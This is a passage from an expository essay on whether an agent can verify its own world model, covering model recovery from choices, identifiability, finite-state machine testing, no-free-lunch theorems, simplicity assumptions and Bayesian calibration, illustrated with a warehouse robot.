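The model the examiner extracts may also differ from the one the robot stores. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model, and Richens and colleagues recover theirs from the policy. The policy reflects the robot's table if the robot uses the table to plan, but a robot that acts from habit could make the right choices even when its table is wrong.

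### Agents that failed completely at some goals

Realistic agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others, so δ is 1 and the bound allows any error. Richens and colleagues tested whether an examiner could still recover a model from such agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned models of it from 500 to 10,000 random steps and used them to plan. A simpler version of the algorithm then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, without access to their models.

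The agents failed completely at some goals at every goal depth and every amount of training, but the estimates were still fairly accurate on average. With the deepest goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000.

For the agents with the most training, using goals deeper than about 100 hardly reduced the error further. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. The environment has 100 situations, so in 10,000 steps an agent visits each one about 100 times. After 100 visits, the observed frequency of an outcome with probability 0.2 is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error the researchers found.

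This is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a model from the choices of an agent that plans with one, at least in a small environment, but it is not evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one. We also can't tell from an average error which transitions are wrong.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and green bets wins half the time, whatever p is. It therefore wins at least half as often as the better bet would, so an agent with a failure rate of one half may know nothing about the gate. For this reason, the extended theorem requires δ to be below one half. With δ = 0.25 and 1,000 pushes, its bound for the gate is 2.3 percentage points, compared with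 1.7 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most three jams in ten pushes" can be met by 176 different sequences of results, but a goal in his version can be met by only two. For example, the agent might choose between betting that the next push will jam and betting that none of the next s pushes will. With p = 0.3, the best agent prefers three clean pushes (probability 0.343) to one jam (0.3), but prefers one jam to four clean pushes (0.240). From these two choices alone, the examiner can conclude that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

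More surprisingly, the theorem still holds if the agent cannot tell which state it is in, even if all states look the same. The goals have no time limit, so after pressing a button the agent can wander at random until it happens to push the gate often enough. It only has to know which bet is better. It may win without knowing that it has, because the goals depend on the real states and not on what the agent observes.

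Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals concern observations rather than states. If all states look the same, an agent can be optimal at such goals without knowing any of the transition probabilities. The robot that mistook a storeroom for the loading bay has a similar problem, since it can achieve the goal "reach a place that looks like the bay" in either room.

### A wrong model that earns enough

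An agent with only one task can perform well indefinitely with a wrong model. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen et al., 2013) describes an algorithm that allows this. The algorithm starts with several representations, or rules for sorting the agent's history into states. A representation is right if it makes the domain Markov. A representation that includes only the robot's position is wrong for the door that is open on even days and locked on odd ones. Adding the day can make it right.

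In *optimistic model selection*, the algorithm calculates the highest average reward consistent with the data so far for each representation. It subtracts a penalty for complexity, chooses the representation with the best result and follows the corresponding policy. The algorithm never tests whether a representation is Markov, but discards it if the rewards fall short of the predicted level by more than chance and estimation error should allow. If it has discarded them all, it starts again with the full set.

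Regret in this setting is the best policy's expected reward over T steps minus the reward the agent actually earned. According to Maillard and colleagues, it grows in proportion to √T with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per step therefore falls to a tenth when the agent takes 100 times as many steps. No agent can achieve a better rate, even if it knows the right representation from the start, but having more candidate representations increases the constant in front of √T.

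Suppose the robot's deliveries never take it through the door. Both representations then lead to the same rewards, and the penalty favours the simpler one, which is wrong. The robot may never discard it. (With some sets of candidates, no course of exploration could identify the right one.)

The algorithm does correct errors that reduce the robot's reward enough. If a wrong representation predicts too much reward, the robot acts on it, gets less than predicted and discards it. If it predicts too little, the right representation will look better, so the robot will try that one. This would have helped the agents that never found the shortcut in Sutton and Barto's maze. But it works only if the right representation is among the candidates, an assumption called realizability.

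### Which parts of the model a task tests

The theorem and the algorithm are compatible because they involve different kinds of success. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions does reasonably well at separate goals for every transition, so an error in its model of any transition would affect its performance. A single reward may depend on very few transitions. If the robot's delivery route uses 200 of the 10,000 situations, it can deliver every parcel with a model that is right about only those 200, which is an overall accuracy of 2 percent.

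The agent may not even need accurate predictions along the route. If it expects a door to be locked but finds it open and drives through, it still completes the delivery. The second premise is therefore false for goals that an agent can reach by reacting to what it finds.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, connect particular goals to particular transitions. They first prove that demanding success at every depth is unrealistic. If an agent chooses its actions only from the present state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal deep enough that it does worse than δ allows. They then consider goals whose best chance of success depends on only one transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, its choices determine the probability of that transition to within

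1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

however badly it does elsewhere. For the gate, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.2 percentage points. With δ = 0.25 it is 10.6 points, because the second term doesn't shrink as n grows. The result is therefore most useful for agents that rarely fall short.

Lu and colleagues mention that some transitions matter more than others, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form in web tasks that depend on those steps. If an agent passes their test for those steps, we have good reason to trust its predictions about them, but it could still be completely wrong about the rest of the site.

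### What the agent can infer from its own successes

If the robot acted as its own examiner and asked itself which button it would press for every possible bet, it would work out the answers from its table and so only get the table back. Richens and colleagues consider a version of their theorem in which the agent does well according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. In that version, the algorithm recovers the agent's model. They also say that their theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

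The algorithm that Lu and colleagues use to certify a transition has a similar limitation, since it requires the true probability as an input, which an examiner could supply but the robot could not. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) draws the same distinction between someone who reads a model from an agent's responses to many tasks and an agent that sees only its own trajectory.

To learn anything about the warehouse, the robot has to attempt the goals. It could draw 1,000 of its 7,000 entries at random and attempt a red-or-green goal for each. If it can reach the right place and read the result correctly, it succeeds at a goal exactly when the entry is right. These attempts are the same as a fresh test, so they would give the same estimate of e and still leave out the 3,000 situations the robot has never met.

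The agent's ordinary deliveries are a much less representative sample, because they involve only the places its owners send it. It could complete every delivery and achieve 95 percent of randomly chosen goals about situations it has met, even though its model describes only 66.5 percent of the warehouse correctly.

### If a model always serves, is it true?

The American philosopher William James argued in 1907 that ideas become true to the extent that they help us deal well with the rest of our experience. On this pragmatist view, the representation that ignores the day is true for a robot whose deliveries never depend on the day. The view is attractive for an agent that learns by exploring, because the robot can tell from its log whether its model has been useful but can't compare the model with the warehouse itself.

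The main objection is that how well a model works depends on the job as well as on the domain. Suppose the owners now send the robot through the door. Its model fails on the first odd day, although the door behaves as it always has. If the model was true until the owners gave the new order, its truth depended on what they wanted. Two robots with different jobs could also have contradictory models of the same door, and both models would count as true.

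A pragmatist could reply that a true model must work for any job the robot might be given, including those it never gets. This avoids the problem, but the possible jobs in the warehouse include a red-or-green goal for every situation. A model would therefore work for all of them only if every prediction matched what happens on the floor, and the robot's record of success covers only the jobs it has tried.

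## When no exploration can settle whether the model is right

Given more time, the warehouse robot could visit new situations and retest old ones, and its estimates would improve. In some domains, though, more time doesn't help, because two different models would fit everything the agent will ever observe. A true model is *identifiable* if some exploration could distinguish it from every other candidate. Identifiability depends on the domain, and often on what the agent knew about the domain beforehand.

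### Choices the agent cannot take back

In 2016 Ronald Ortner described an agent that has only four candidate models, knows that one of them is true, and still may be unable to find out which. As in optimistic model selection, each model is a rule for sorting the agent's history into states. The agent first observes o and can then take action a₁ or a₂. Models 1 and 2 differ only in how they sort the history in which the agent has just observed o and taken a₂, and models 3 and 4 differ only in how they sort the history in which it has just observed o and taken a₁.

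If the agent starts with a₁, the one history that could separate models 1 and 2 never occurs, and if it starts with a₂, it can never separate models 3 and 4. Starting with a₁ happens to do no harm if model 3 is true, but the agent has to choose before it knows anything, and neither choice works for all four models.

Going back to the starting place doesn't help, because the agent's history is longer by then, and models 1 and 2 agree about all longer histories. As a physical example, suppose a robot finds two sealed crates, each full or empty, and opening either one destroys the contents of the other. Opening a crate rules out two of the four possibilities. The remaining two differ only in whether the other crate was full, which the robot can no longer check.

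To compare a₁ and a₂ as first actions, the agent has to take its first step twice from the same starting state. The WorldTest protocol of Warrier and colleagues allows this because an agent can restart its world whenever it likes, so it could try a₁ the first time and a₂ the second. Two identical robots in identical buildings could also try one action each and share the results. A single robot on Mars can't restart its world, so it can try only one of the two as its first action.

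When outcomes involve chance, the agent may fail to identify the true model even after observing the decisive history. Suppose one model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and its rival 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 trials are enough to tell them apart with 95 percent confidence, but a history that occurs only once provides only one trial. Ortner notes that an agent can identify the true model in the long run under certain conditions, including that one fixed way of behaving keeps returning it to every situation. He thinks few learning problems meet these conditions. For example, a robot that always takes the same action in the same state never tries the other actions.

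### A light with two buttons

The robot fails with the crates because it can't repeat the experiment. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 that an experimenter who can repeat everything may still be unable to identify a machine. He studied *finite-state machines*, devices with a finite number of internal states. The input and the current state together determine the machine's output and its next state. The experimenter sees the inputs and outputs but not the states.

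Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a longer experiment. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) give a short argument for this in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a second machine can behave exactly like the first for N inputs and differently after that, so it passes every test.

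A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with a light and two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. Someone experiments with it for an hour and finds that button 1 turns the light on if it was off, button 0 turns it off if it was on, and nothing else happens. A machine with two states explains all of this. But if nobody pressed button 1 four times in a row during that hour, a machine that behaves differently after four such presses explains it too.

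In this case random pressing would probably expose the difference, since 100 random presses include four 1s in a row about 97 percent of the time. But the machine could instead respond to one particular sequence of 40 presses, out of about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. Moore used such machines, called combination locks, to show how long an experiment might have to be.

The warehouse robot doesn't have this problem, because it always recognises its situation and the same action there always has the same result. But if it couldn't observe the day, it would have the problem with the door that is open on even days and locked on odd ones. The day would then be a hidden state, and the robot could not rule out a more complicated timetable that also matched all its visits.

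### What a limit on the number of states buys

Suppose we can reset the box and know that it has at most K states. According to the lecture, every state is then fewer than K presses from the start, so trying every sequence of K presses, with a reset before each one, will visit them all.

Visiting every state is not enough to know how the machine behaves, because the tester can't see which visits were to the same state. For example, suppose two boxes each have one button and a light. After successive presses, the first box's light is off, off, on, and this pattern repeats. The second box's light is off, off, on, off, on, and keeps alternating. Each box has three states, and they agree for four presses but differ on the fifth. If two machines with at most K states each behave differently, some sequence of at most 2K − 1 presses will expose the difference.

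A tester who already has a model can manage with far fewer tests. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gives a method for checking a software design that may be wrong against the correct version. For an agent, the design is its model and the correct version is the domain. Suppose the model has n states and the domain at most m. Chow's method uses two sets of input sequences:

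- P contains enough sequences to bring the model to each of its states and then try each input there.
- W contains sequences that tell the model's states apart, so that any two states respond differently to at least one of them.

Each test is a sequence from P, followed by up to m − n arbitrary inputs, followed by a sequence from W. Chow proved that if the domain responds to all these tests as the model predicts, the two are equivalent, which means they'll respond identically to every sequence of inputs. His proof assumes that both start in a fixed state and can reach all their other states.

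The arbitrary inputs in the middle help detect hidden states. If the domain passes the tests, the sequences in W sort its states into at least n groups, because the model has n states that respond differently. If some group still contains two states that behave differently in the long run, putting one more arbitrary input before W splits at least one group. After m − n such inputs there are at least m groups, and since there are at most m states, each state has its own group. Without the limit m, the tester would never know when to stop adding inputs.

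For the light, P consists of the empty sequence, 0, 1, 10 and 11. W contains only a single press of button 1, which turns the light on in one state and changes nothing in the other. If the box has no more states than the model, three tests are enough: 01, 101 and 111. These tests would miss a box whose light goes off on the fourth press of button 1 in a row. That box has four states, two more than the model. Allowing for two extra states takes 12 tests, one of which is 11111.

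| Extra states allowed for | Tests | Presses | Time at one press per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 12 | 56 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 3,072 | 38,912 | 11 hours |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 71 million | 2.3 years |
| 40 | 3.3 trillion | 141 trillion | 4.5 million years |

The number of tests doubles with each extra state because there are two buttons. For a robot with ten actions, the number would grow tenfold with each extra state. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) bounds the number of tests by a constant times n² × |I|^(e+1), where |I| is the number of possible inputs and e the number of extra states. It reports that later methods often need fewer tests in practice, but that none improves on Chow's in the worst case. The exponential factor comes from the arbitrary inputs, which no method can leave out.

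Learning programs also use tests that assume a limit on the number of states a machine has. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), these tests are an efficient way to find counterexamples to a hypothesis about a machine. A counterexample proves the hypothesis wrong. If the tests find none, the hypothesis is right only if the machine's number of states is within the assumed limit.

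Chow's method doesn't supply this limit. He points out that the tester has no access to the correct version, and so has to estimate its number of states by judgement. He tried the method with pencil and paper on three designs, assuming each time that the correct version had the same number of states as the design. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, it took about 400 tests and found eight errors. For one module of a process control system, it took 48 tests and found a subtle error that two common testing strategies could have missed. These errors were real whatever the correct number of states was, but passing the tests would have proved a design correct only if his assumption held.

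Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can usually justify assuming that a domain has only a few more states than the model. One overlooked yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. If an agent's model has 1,000 states and the domain contains a hidden switch that affects every state, the domain may have 1,000 extra states. Allowing for them multiplies the number of tests by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, if the agent has two actions.

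Vaandrager and Melse suggest limiting the depth of the hidden states instead of their number. The tester lists some familiar input sequences, usually ones that reach each state of the model, and assumes that every state of the real machine can be reached by following one of these sequences with at most k more inputs. They prove that some existing methods, including Chow's, already cover all such machines. For the light, the 12 tests that allow for two extra states also rule out every other machine whose states are all within two presses of the familiar sequences. Such a machine can have as many as 11 states.

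This is a considerable gain and requires no extra tests, but a combination lock 40 presses deep still passes all 12. The new assumption can also fail where the old one holds. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), which extends Chow's method to more general machines, gives an example with a four-state model in which limiting the depth excludes some machines with four or fewer states. To choose between limiting the depth and limiting the number of states, an agent needs some idea of how states are hidden in the domain.

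### Places that look the same

The last two examples involve one obstacle each. *The Power of a Pebble* (Bender, Fernández and colleagues, 2002) describes a robot that has to map a network of n places. Each place has d exits, numbered 1 to d, and the passages are one-way. The robot can always get from any place to any other, so no choice is irreversible in the way that opening a crate is. But every place looks the same, so the robot can't even tell whether the network has many places or just one whose exits all lead back to it.

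If the robot has a pebble that it can drop, recognise and pick up again, and it knows a route that returns to its starting place, it can map that route. It drops the pebble at the start, walks the route and notes each step at which it sees the pebble. If it sees the pebble after three steps and again after six, it was at the starting place both times. It then moves the pebble to the first place it hasn't yet identified and walks the route again. After at most n rounds, it knows which steps led to the same places and can draw the map.

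The difficulty is finding a route that leads back to where the robot started. The passages are one-way, so the robot can't retrace its steps to fetch its pebble. If it drops the pebble before it knows a route back, it may not find it again in any reasonable time. But the obvious way to discover such a route is to drop the pebble and see whether the robot comes across it again.

Knowing an upper limit on n solves this problem. Because there are only n places, a robot that always takes exit 1 must enter a loop within n moves and then stay in it. If the robot knows that n is at most 100, it can take exit 1 a hundred times, drop the pebble and be certain of finding it within another hundred moves. Without a limit on n, the robot can't tell whether it has entered the loop yet.

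Bender and colleagues use this idea, plus much further work to join the partial maps, to prove that one pebble is enough to map the network in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the limit on n. If the robot knows no limit, the number of pebbles it needs for efficient mapping grows in proportion to log log n, so no fixed number is enough to map every network efficiently. This growth is extremely slow. Going from 10,000 places to 100 million raises log log n (with logarithms to base 2) from 3.7 to 4.7.

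"Efficient" is a technical term here. Even if the robot is given a procedure for finding its bearings, the upper bound on its steps grows as n⁸d², so doubling the number of places multiplies the bound by 256. The researchers say their algorithms are too slow to be immediately practical even for modest networks. Knowing a limit on n makes mapping faster but isn't essential, since Bender and Slonim had shown earlier that a robot with one pebble and no such limit can map any network in exponential time.

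In Moore's result, no amount of time is enough without a limit on the number of states. Here, the robot can tell when its map of the network is complete. Once it has followed all d exits of every place on the map, and each has led to a place already on the map, the network has no other places to find.

The warehouse robot recognises where it is without a pebble, so it could use the same test. If it had tried every action in every state it had met, and had never arrived in a new state, it would have the limit on the size of the warehouse that its visit counts can't provide. But it would have to know all the actions available to it, unlike the agents of Halpern and colleagues. Its sensor would also have to be reliable. If the robot goes through the only door to a new wing, misreads the result as "still in the corridor" and records that, its map can look finished when a whole wing is missing.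 (In practice it would notice on the next step, if it checked.)

### Situations the agent has not met

So far the agent has had some structure to work with, such as a short list of candidates or a limit on the number of states. Now suppose the robot has seen 7,000 situations and tries to predict what happens in the other 3,000, with no assumption about how they relate to the first 7,000.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no inference from observed cases to unobserved ones has a non-circular justification. As *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) summarises his argument, such inferences assume that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones, and anyone who defends this assumption by saying that it has worked before is making the same kind of inference. The philosopher Nelson Goodman added in the twentieth century that things resemble each other in many respects,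 and that we can't learn from experience alone which respects to rely on.

David Wolpert reached a similar conclusion by counting in his no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s. In the simplest version, the robot only has to predict whether an action will succeed or fail, and a learning algorithm is any rule that turns the robot's observations into predictions for situations it hasn't met. With three such situations, there are eight possible combinations of success and failure. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets all three situations right in one combination, two right in three combinations, one right in three, and none right in one. These counts are therefore the same for every algorithm.

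*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that every learning algorithm has each possible level of error in equally many possible learning situations. If these situations are all equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2. For the robot, g, the share of unseen situations it guesses right, then averages 0.5, and F averages 0.665 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.815. An algorithm that always predicted the opposite of what experience suggests would do equally well. If there are k possible results instead of two, the average g is 1/k.

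The theorem concerns what Wolpert calls *off-training-set error*, which excludes cases the learner has already seen. It therefore does not undermine the fresh tests the robot used to estimate e, because those tests and the claim they support concern the same 7,000 situations.

The obvious objection is that not all possibilities are equally probable. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies equal probability as the crucial assumption in the argument, and *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* questions it at length. The assumption has definite consequences, even though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. With 3,000 unseen situations, an agent that made this assumption would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that between 47 and 53 percent of its guesses were right. It could also never learn from experience. After seeing 6,999 identical doors open, it would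 still put the probability of the next one opening at one half.

A second version of the theorem avoids the assumption. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that any learner that has seen at most half of the possible cases will do badly in some domain. In that domain, it has at least a 10 percent chance of being wrong about at least 10 percent of all cases, although a perfect description of the domain exists. The proof averages over all possible domains, but only as an intermediate step. At least half the cases are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4, and at least one domain must have an error that high. An agent therefore can't have a guarantee that covers every possible domain, though the theorem doesn't show that the agent is likely to be in a bad one.

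In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert emphasizes that how well an algorithm does on unseen cases depends on how closely its assumptions match the actual probabilities of the different domains. So an agent can't have better grounds for trusting its predictions about unseen situations than it has for believing that its assumptions match those probabilities.

### If a few laws govern the domain

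Most of the domains in Wolpert's count have no pattern. There are 2³⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign success or failure to the robot's 3,000 unseen situations, but there are fewer than 2²⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 2,900 bits, so fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these assignments can be described that briefly. A real warehouse belongs to this tiny minority because the same shelving and physics recur in every aisle.

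Lattimore and Hutter (2011) base their reply on this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They argue that a general preference for simple explanations is enough for an algorithm to succeed, although people often take the theorems to show that it needs knowledge of its particular domain. They describe an algorithm that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, performs well on all problems that have structure. They consider failure on the other problems unimportant because those have no pattern to find.

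If the domain does follow a short law, a small sample can support a claim about all of it. Suppose a single exact law, which takes fewer than 100 bits to write down, determines the result in every situation. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. The robot checks n situations, drawn at random from the whole domain, and keeps a law that fits them all. A law that is wrong in more than a share ε of the domain passes all n checks with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such law passes is therefore less than

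2¹⁰⁰ × e^(−εn)

For ε = 0.05, this falls below 5 percent after about 1,450 checks. The robot could then be 95 percent confident that its law is right in at least 95 percent of the domain. The size of the domain doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 1,450 checks would do for a warehouse with ten billion situations. (With an unreliable sensor the robot would need more, since the true law would fail some checks too. On the other hand, a good law would help it find its misreadings, which would stand out as exceptions.)

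This result is much stronger than anything the robot can get by counting visits. But it requires a random draw from the whole domain, and the robot can draw only from places it has been. Suppose all its checks come from the near side of a ramp that it avoids. They fit a law that the floor is level everywhere, but they also fit a law that the floor is level up to the ramp and slopes beyond it. Both laws are short, and no observation on the near side can show which is right.

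A preference for simplicity does separate the two laws. One common rule halves a law's initial probability for every additional bit it takes to write down. If mentioning the ramp takes ten more bits, the second law starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable than the first. The ratio stays at 1,024 after any number of checks on the near side, because both laws predict every result there equally well. The robot may be very confident that the floor is level beyond the ramp, but its preference for that law comes entirely from the rule about bits.

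### What supports the assumption of simple laws

The rule about bits is a claim about the world, and it could be false. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines whether simplicity explains why large learned models predict well. It describes a preference for simpler models as a substantive assumption about which models are good, one that still needs to be justified.

Changing the statistical method doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains, a Bayesian statistician states it openly by giving some hypotheses more initial probability than others. A frequentist assigns no such probabilities, but introduces the assumption by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* argues that a general procedure for deciding which assumptions are adequate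 wouldn't solve the problem either, because the procedure would have assumptions of its own, and the agent would have to decide whether those were adequate.

Simplicity also depends on the language in which the agent writes its laws. Suppose the robot's language has a word "flevel", meaning "level on the near side of the ramp and sloping beyond it". The law "the floor is flevel everywhere" is then as short as "the floor is level everywhere". This is a form of Goodman's point, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* counts the choice of language as part of the assumption. Defenders of universal simplicity measures can reply that a law's length in two programming languages differs by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That difference matters little for laws millions of bits long, but the robot's only reason to favor a level floor is a matter of ten bits, and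 a translator is usually much longer than that.

One could accept simplicity as a basic principle without further support. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* discusses one such proposal, Chen's (2025) "principle of nomic simplicity", which holds that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. This may be the best anyone can do for physics as a whole, since there is nothing more general from which to derive the principle. It is less convincing for the robot's model of a warehouse, which consists largely of local facts, such as where the builders put a ramp or which doors the staff keep locked. The laws of physics may be simple and the same everywhere, but they don't determine these facts, and a world with simple laws can contain very complicated arrangements of things.

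The robot can get some evidence for a narrower assumption. Before entering each new aisle, it can write down what its laws predict there, and then check. If the laws hold in all 20 new aisles it tries, it can be 95 percent confident that they fail in at most about 14 percent of aisles, provided that the 20 are like a random sample of them. A single failure would show that the laws don't hold everywhere.

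But the test supports predictions only about aisles that the robot might equally well have entered next. The robot had a reason to avoid the ramp, so its 20 successes are weak evidence about the far side. Its builders may know that one contractor laid the whole floor to a single plan, which would be a good reason to expect level ground there too. They would have to tell the robot this, because it could not have learned it by exploring the near side.

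## Whether an agent can trust its own estimate of its accuracy

The warehouse robot estimated its model's accuracy using the same sensor, memory and designers' assumptions about how to interpret readings that it had used to build the model. A fault in any of these can put errors into the model and also hide them. The robot's fresh tests correctly showed that about 5 percent of its entries are wrong, but only because we assumed that it could read the results reliably.

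### A confident choice between two wrong hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a probability. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about its table. According to the first, each entry is wrong with probability 1 percent, and according to the second, 10 percent. It starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. It then tests 1,000 entries, and 50 of them fail. The second hypothesis makes this result more probable than the first does by a factor of

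(0.10/0.01)⁵⁰ × (0.90/0.99)⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁰

The robot now estimates that 10 percent of its entries are wrong, and it puts the chance that this estimate is mistaken at about 1 in 48 billion. The true figure is 5 percent. If the robot tests more entries and they keep failing at the same rate, it will become even more certain of its estimate.

The robot calculated correctly, and the second hypothesis does fit the tests far better than the first. But the two probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other, and the robot cannot assign any probability to both hypotheses being wrong.

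The robot's hypotheses violate the realizability assumption, which for a Bayesian agent means that it gave the true domain a probability above zero at the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists what can go wrong when this assumption fails. The agent's probabilities may not match how often things happen, as when the robot expects 100 failures in 1,000 tests and gets 50. The agent's estimates of averages may also be arbitrarily bad, and it may be wrong about hidden quantities and what causes what.

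The agent may also keep changing its mind forever. Suppose a gate jams on half of all pushes, at random, and the robot's only hypotheses are that it jams on a quarter of them and that it jams on three quarters. Each jam triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and each clean push divides them by three. After 100 pushes, the numbers of jams and clean pushes will typically differ by about eight. A difference of eight multiplies the odds in favour of one hypothesis by 3⁸, or 6,561, so the robot will be more than 99.9 percent sure of a false hypothesis. If it keeps pushing, the lead will eventually reverse, and the robot will become just as sure of the other hypothesis.

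Even without realizability, the probability that the robot gives to any record of results is at least half of what its better hypothesis gives, because that hypothesis started with a probability of one half. The robot's predictions are therefore almost as good as that hypothesis's predictions, however long the record is, but the hypothesis may still be poor.

### Why the agent cannot consider every possibility

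The robot could avoid this mistake by considering every error rate from 0 to 100 percent, and its estimate would then settle near 5 percent. Considering every way the world might be is much harder. *Embedded Agency* describes a theoretical agent called AIXI that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers.

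A real agent is part of its environment and therefore smaller than the environment. To model the environment in every detail, the agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that part of the model would need to be as big as the whole agent.

The warehouse example avoids this difficulty because the domain leaves out the robot's own workings. A complete table of 10,000 entries, at 14 bits each, takes up only 17.5 kilobytes. But if what happened on the floor also depended on the contents of that memory, each of the 140,000 bits would double the number of states. The table would then need entries for 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, more than any memory could hold.

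A model can also change what it describes. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone tries to map a road while a crew is still building it, and the crew looks at each map and then builds a different route. No map that the crew sees can be accurate, however much paper the mapmaker has.

The world could still have a short description. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions but only be able to approximate their consequences. It would have the right hypothesis but couldn't use it in the normal Bayesian way, because it wouldn't know the probability of each observation under that hypothesis.

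### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its forecasts imply. For example, rain falls on 30 percent of the days for which it forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. A forecaster is *coherent* if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated if it learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next.

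Suppose an agent forecasts a series of events, giving each a probability just beforehand, and an examiner picks out some of the forecasts by any rule that doesn't depend on how they turn out. Dawid's theorem states that, if the examiner goes on picking forecasts forever, the agent must be certain that the difference between the average picked forecast and the share of those events that happened will approach zero.

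The agent's forecast Ŷᵢ is its own expectation of Yᵢ, so it expects each error Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ to be zero on average, whatever happened before. The errors are like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where no rule for choosing when to bet gives an advantage. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to such errors, so the agent must believe that the chance that p and π differ by t or more is at most 2e^(−2kt²). Before making 1,000 forecasts, it must put the chance that their average error will be at least 10 percentage points in either direction at no more than about four in a billion.

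Suppose the robot that is sure of a 10 percent error rate tests another 10,000 entries and only 500 fail. It expected 1,000 failures, but it can explain the difference only as extraordinary luck, and it still gives the next entry a 10 percent chance of failing. As Dawid puts it, a coherent forecaster must completely discount the possibility of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

Dawid did not think that any realistic forecaster would believe this. He concluded that an agent should treat its own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and change or replace them if they keep failing. He admitted that such a change is incoherent and might not improve its forecasts. He also doubted that a coherent agent could take its own record into account so thoroughly that it would never be miscalibrated, and Oakes (1985) proved that this is impossible.

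In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane defended coherence. He argued that a complete set of probabilities would already include the agent's response to every possible observation, even to scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet. An agent that had considered all this would have no reason to change its planned responses. But Kadane also said that no person could produce such a set. The robot can't either, as it left out the correct error rate.

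### Certainty of success where failure is typical

Belot (2013) draws a harsher conclusion from theorems of this kind, arguing in *Bayesian Orgulity* that they force Bayesian agents to be arrogant ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose a robot records each day whether a door is open and must judge whether the record, continued forever, would settle into a repeating pattern. No finite record can answer the question, because any record could be followed by a repeating pattern or not. Belot calls the robot open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further observations would bring its probability of a repeating pattern to at least one half and others would bring it below one half.

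Someone who controlled the door could make such a robot keep changing its mind forever. They would repeat a pattern until the robot's probability reached one half, break the pattern until it fell below one half, and then start over. Belot shows that records with this effect are *typical* in a sense from topology, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns adding as many days as they like to the record. A set of records is typical if the second player can force the final record into it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player can do so by using each turn to make the robot change its mind again.

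Belot objects that a Bayesian agent must give probability zero to the set of records on which it fails. He doesn't blame it for failing, because every open-minded method fails in this way, including methods that don't use probabilities. A Bayesian agent can be modest about other questions. If it sees only the results of coin tosses, for example, it can admit that it will never learn whether the coin is a nickel or a dime, because any sequence of results is as likely with one as with the other.

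In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot proves a similar result about forecasts. Whatever method a forecaster uses, the records on which it is miscalibrated are typical, although a Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated. For example, if someone locks the door whenever the robot forecasts at least a 50 percent chance that it will be open, and opens it otherwise, the robot's forecasts will be badly wrong on average.

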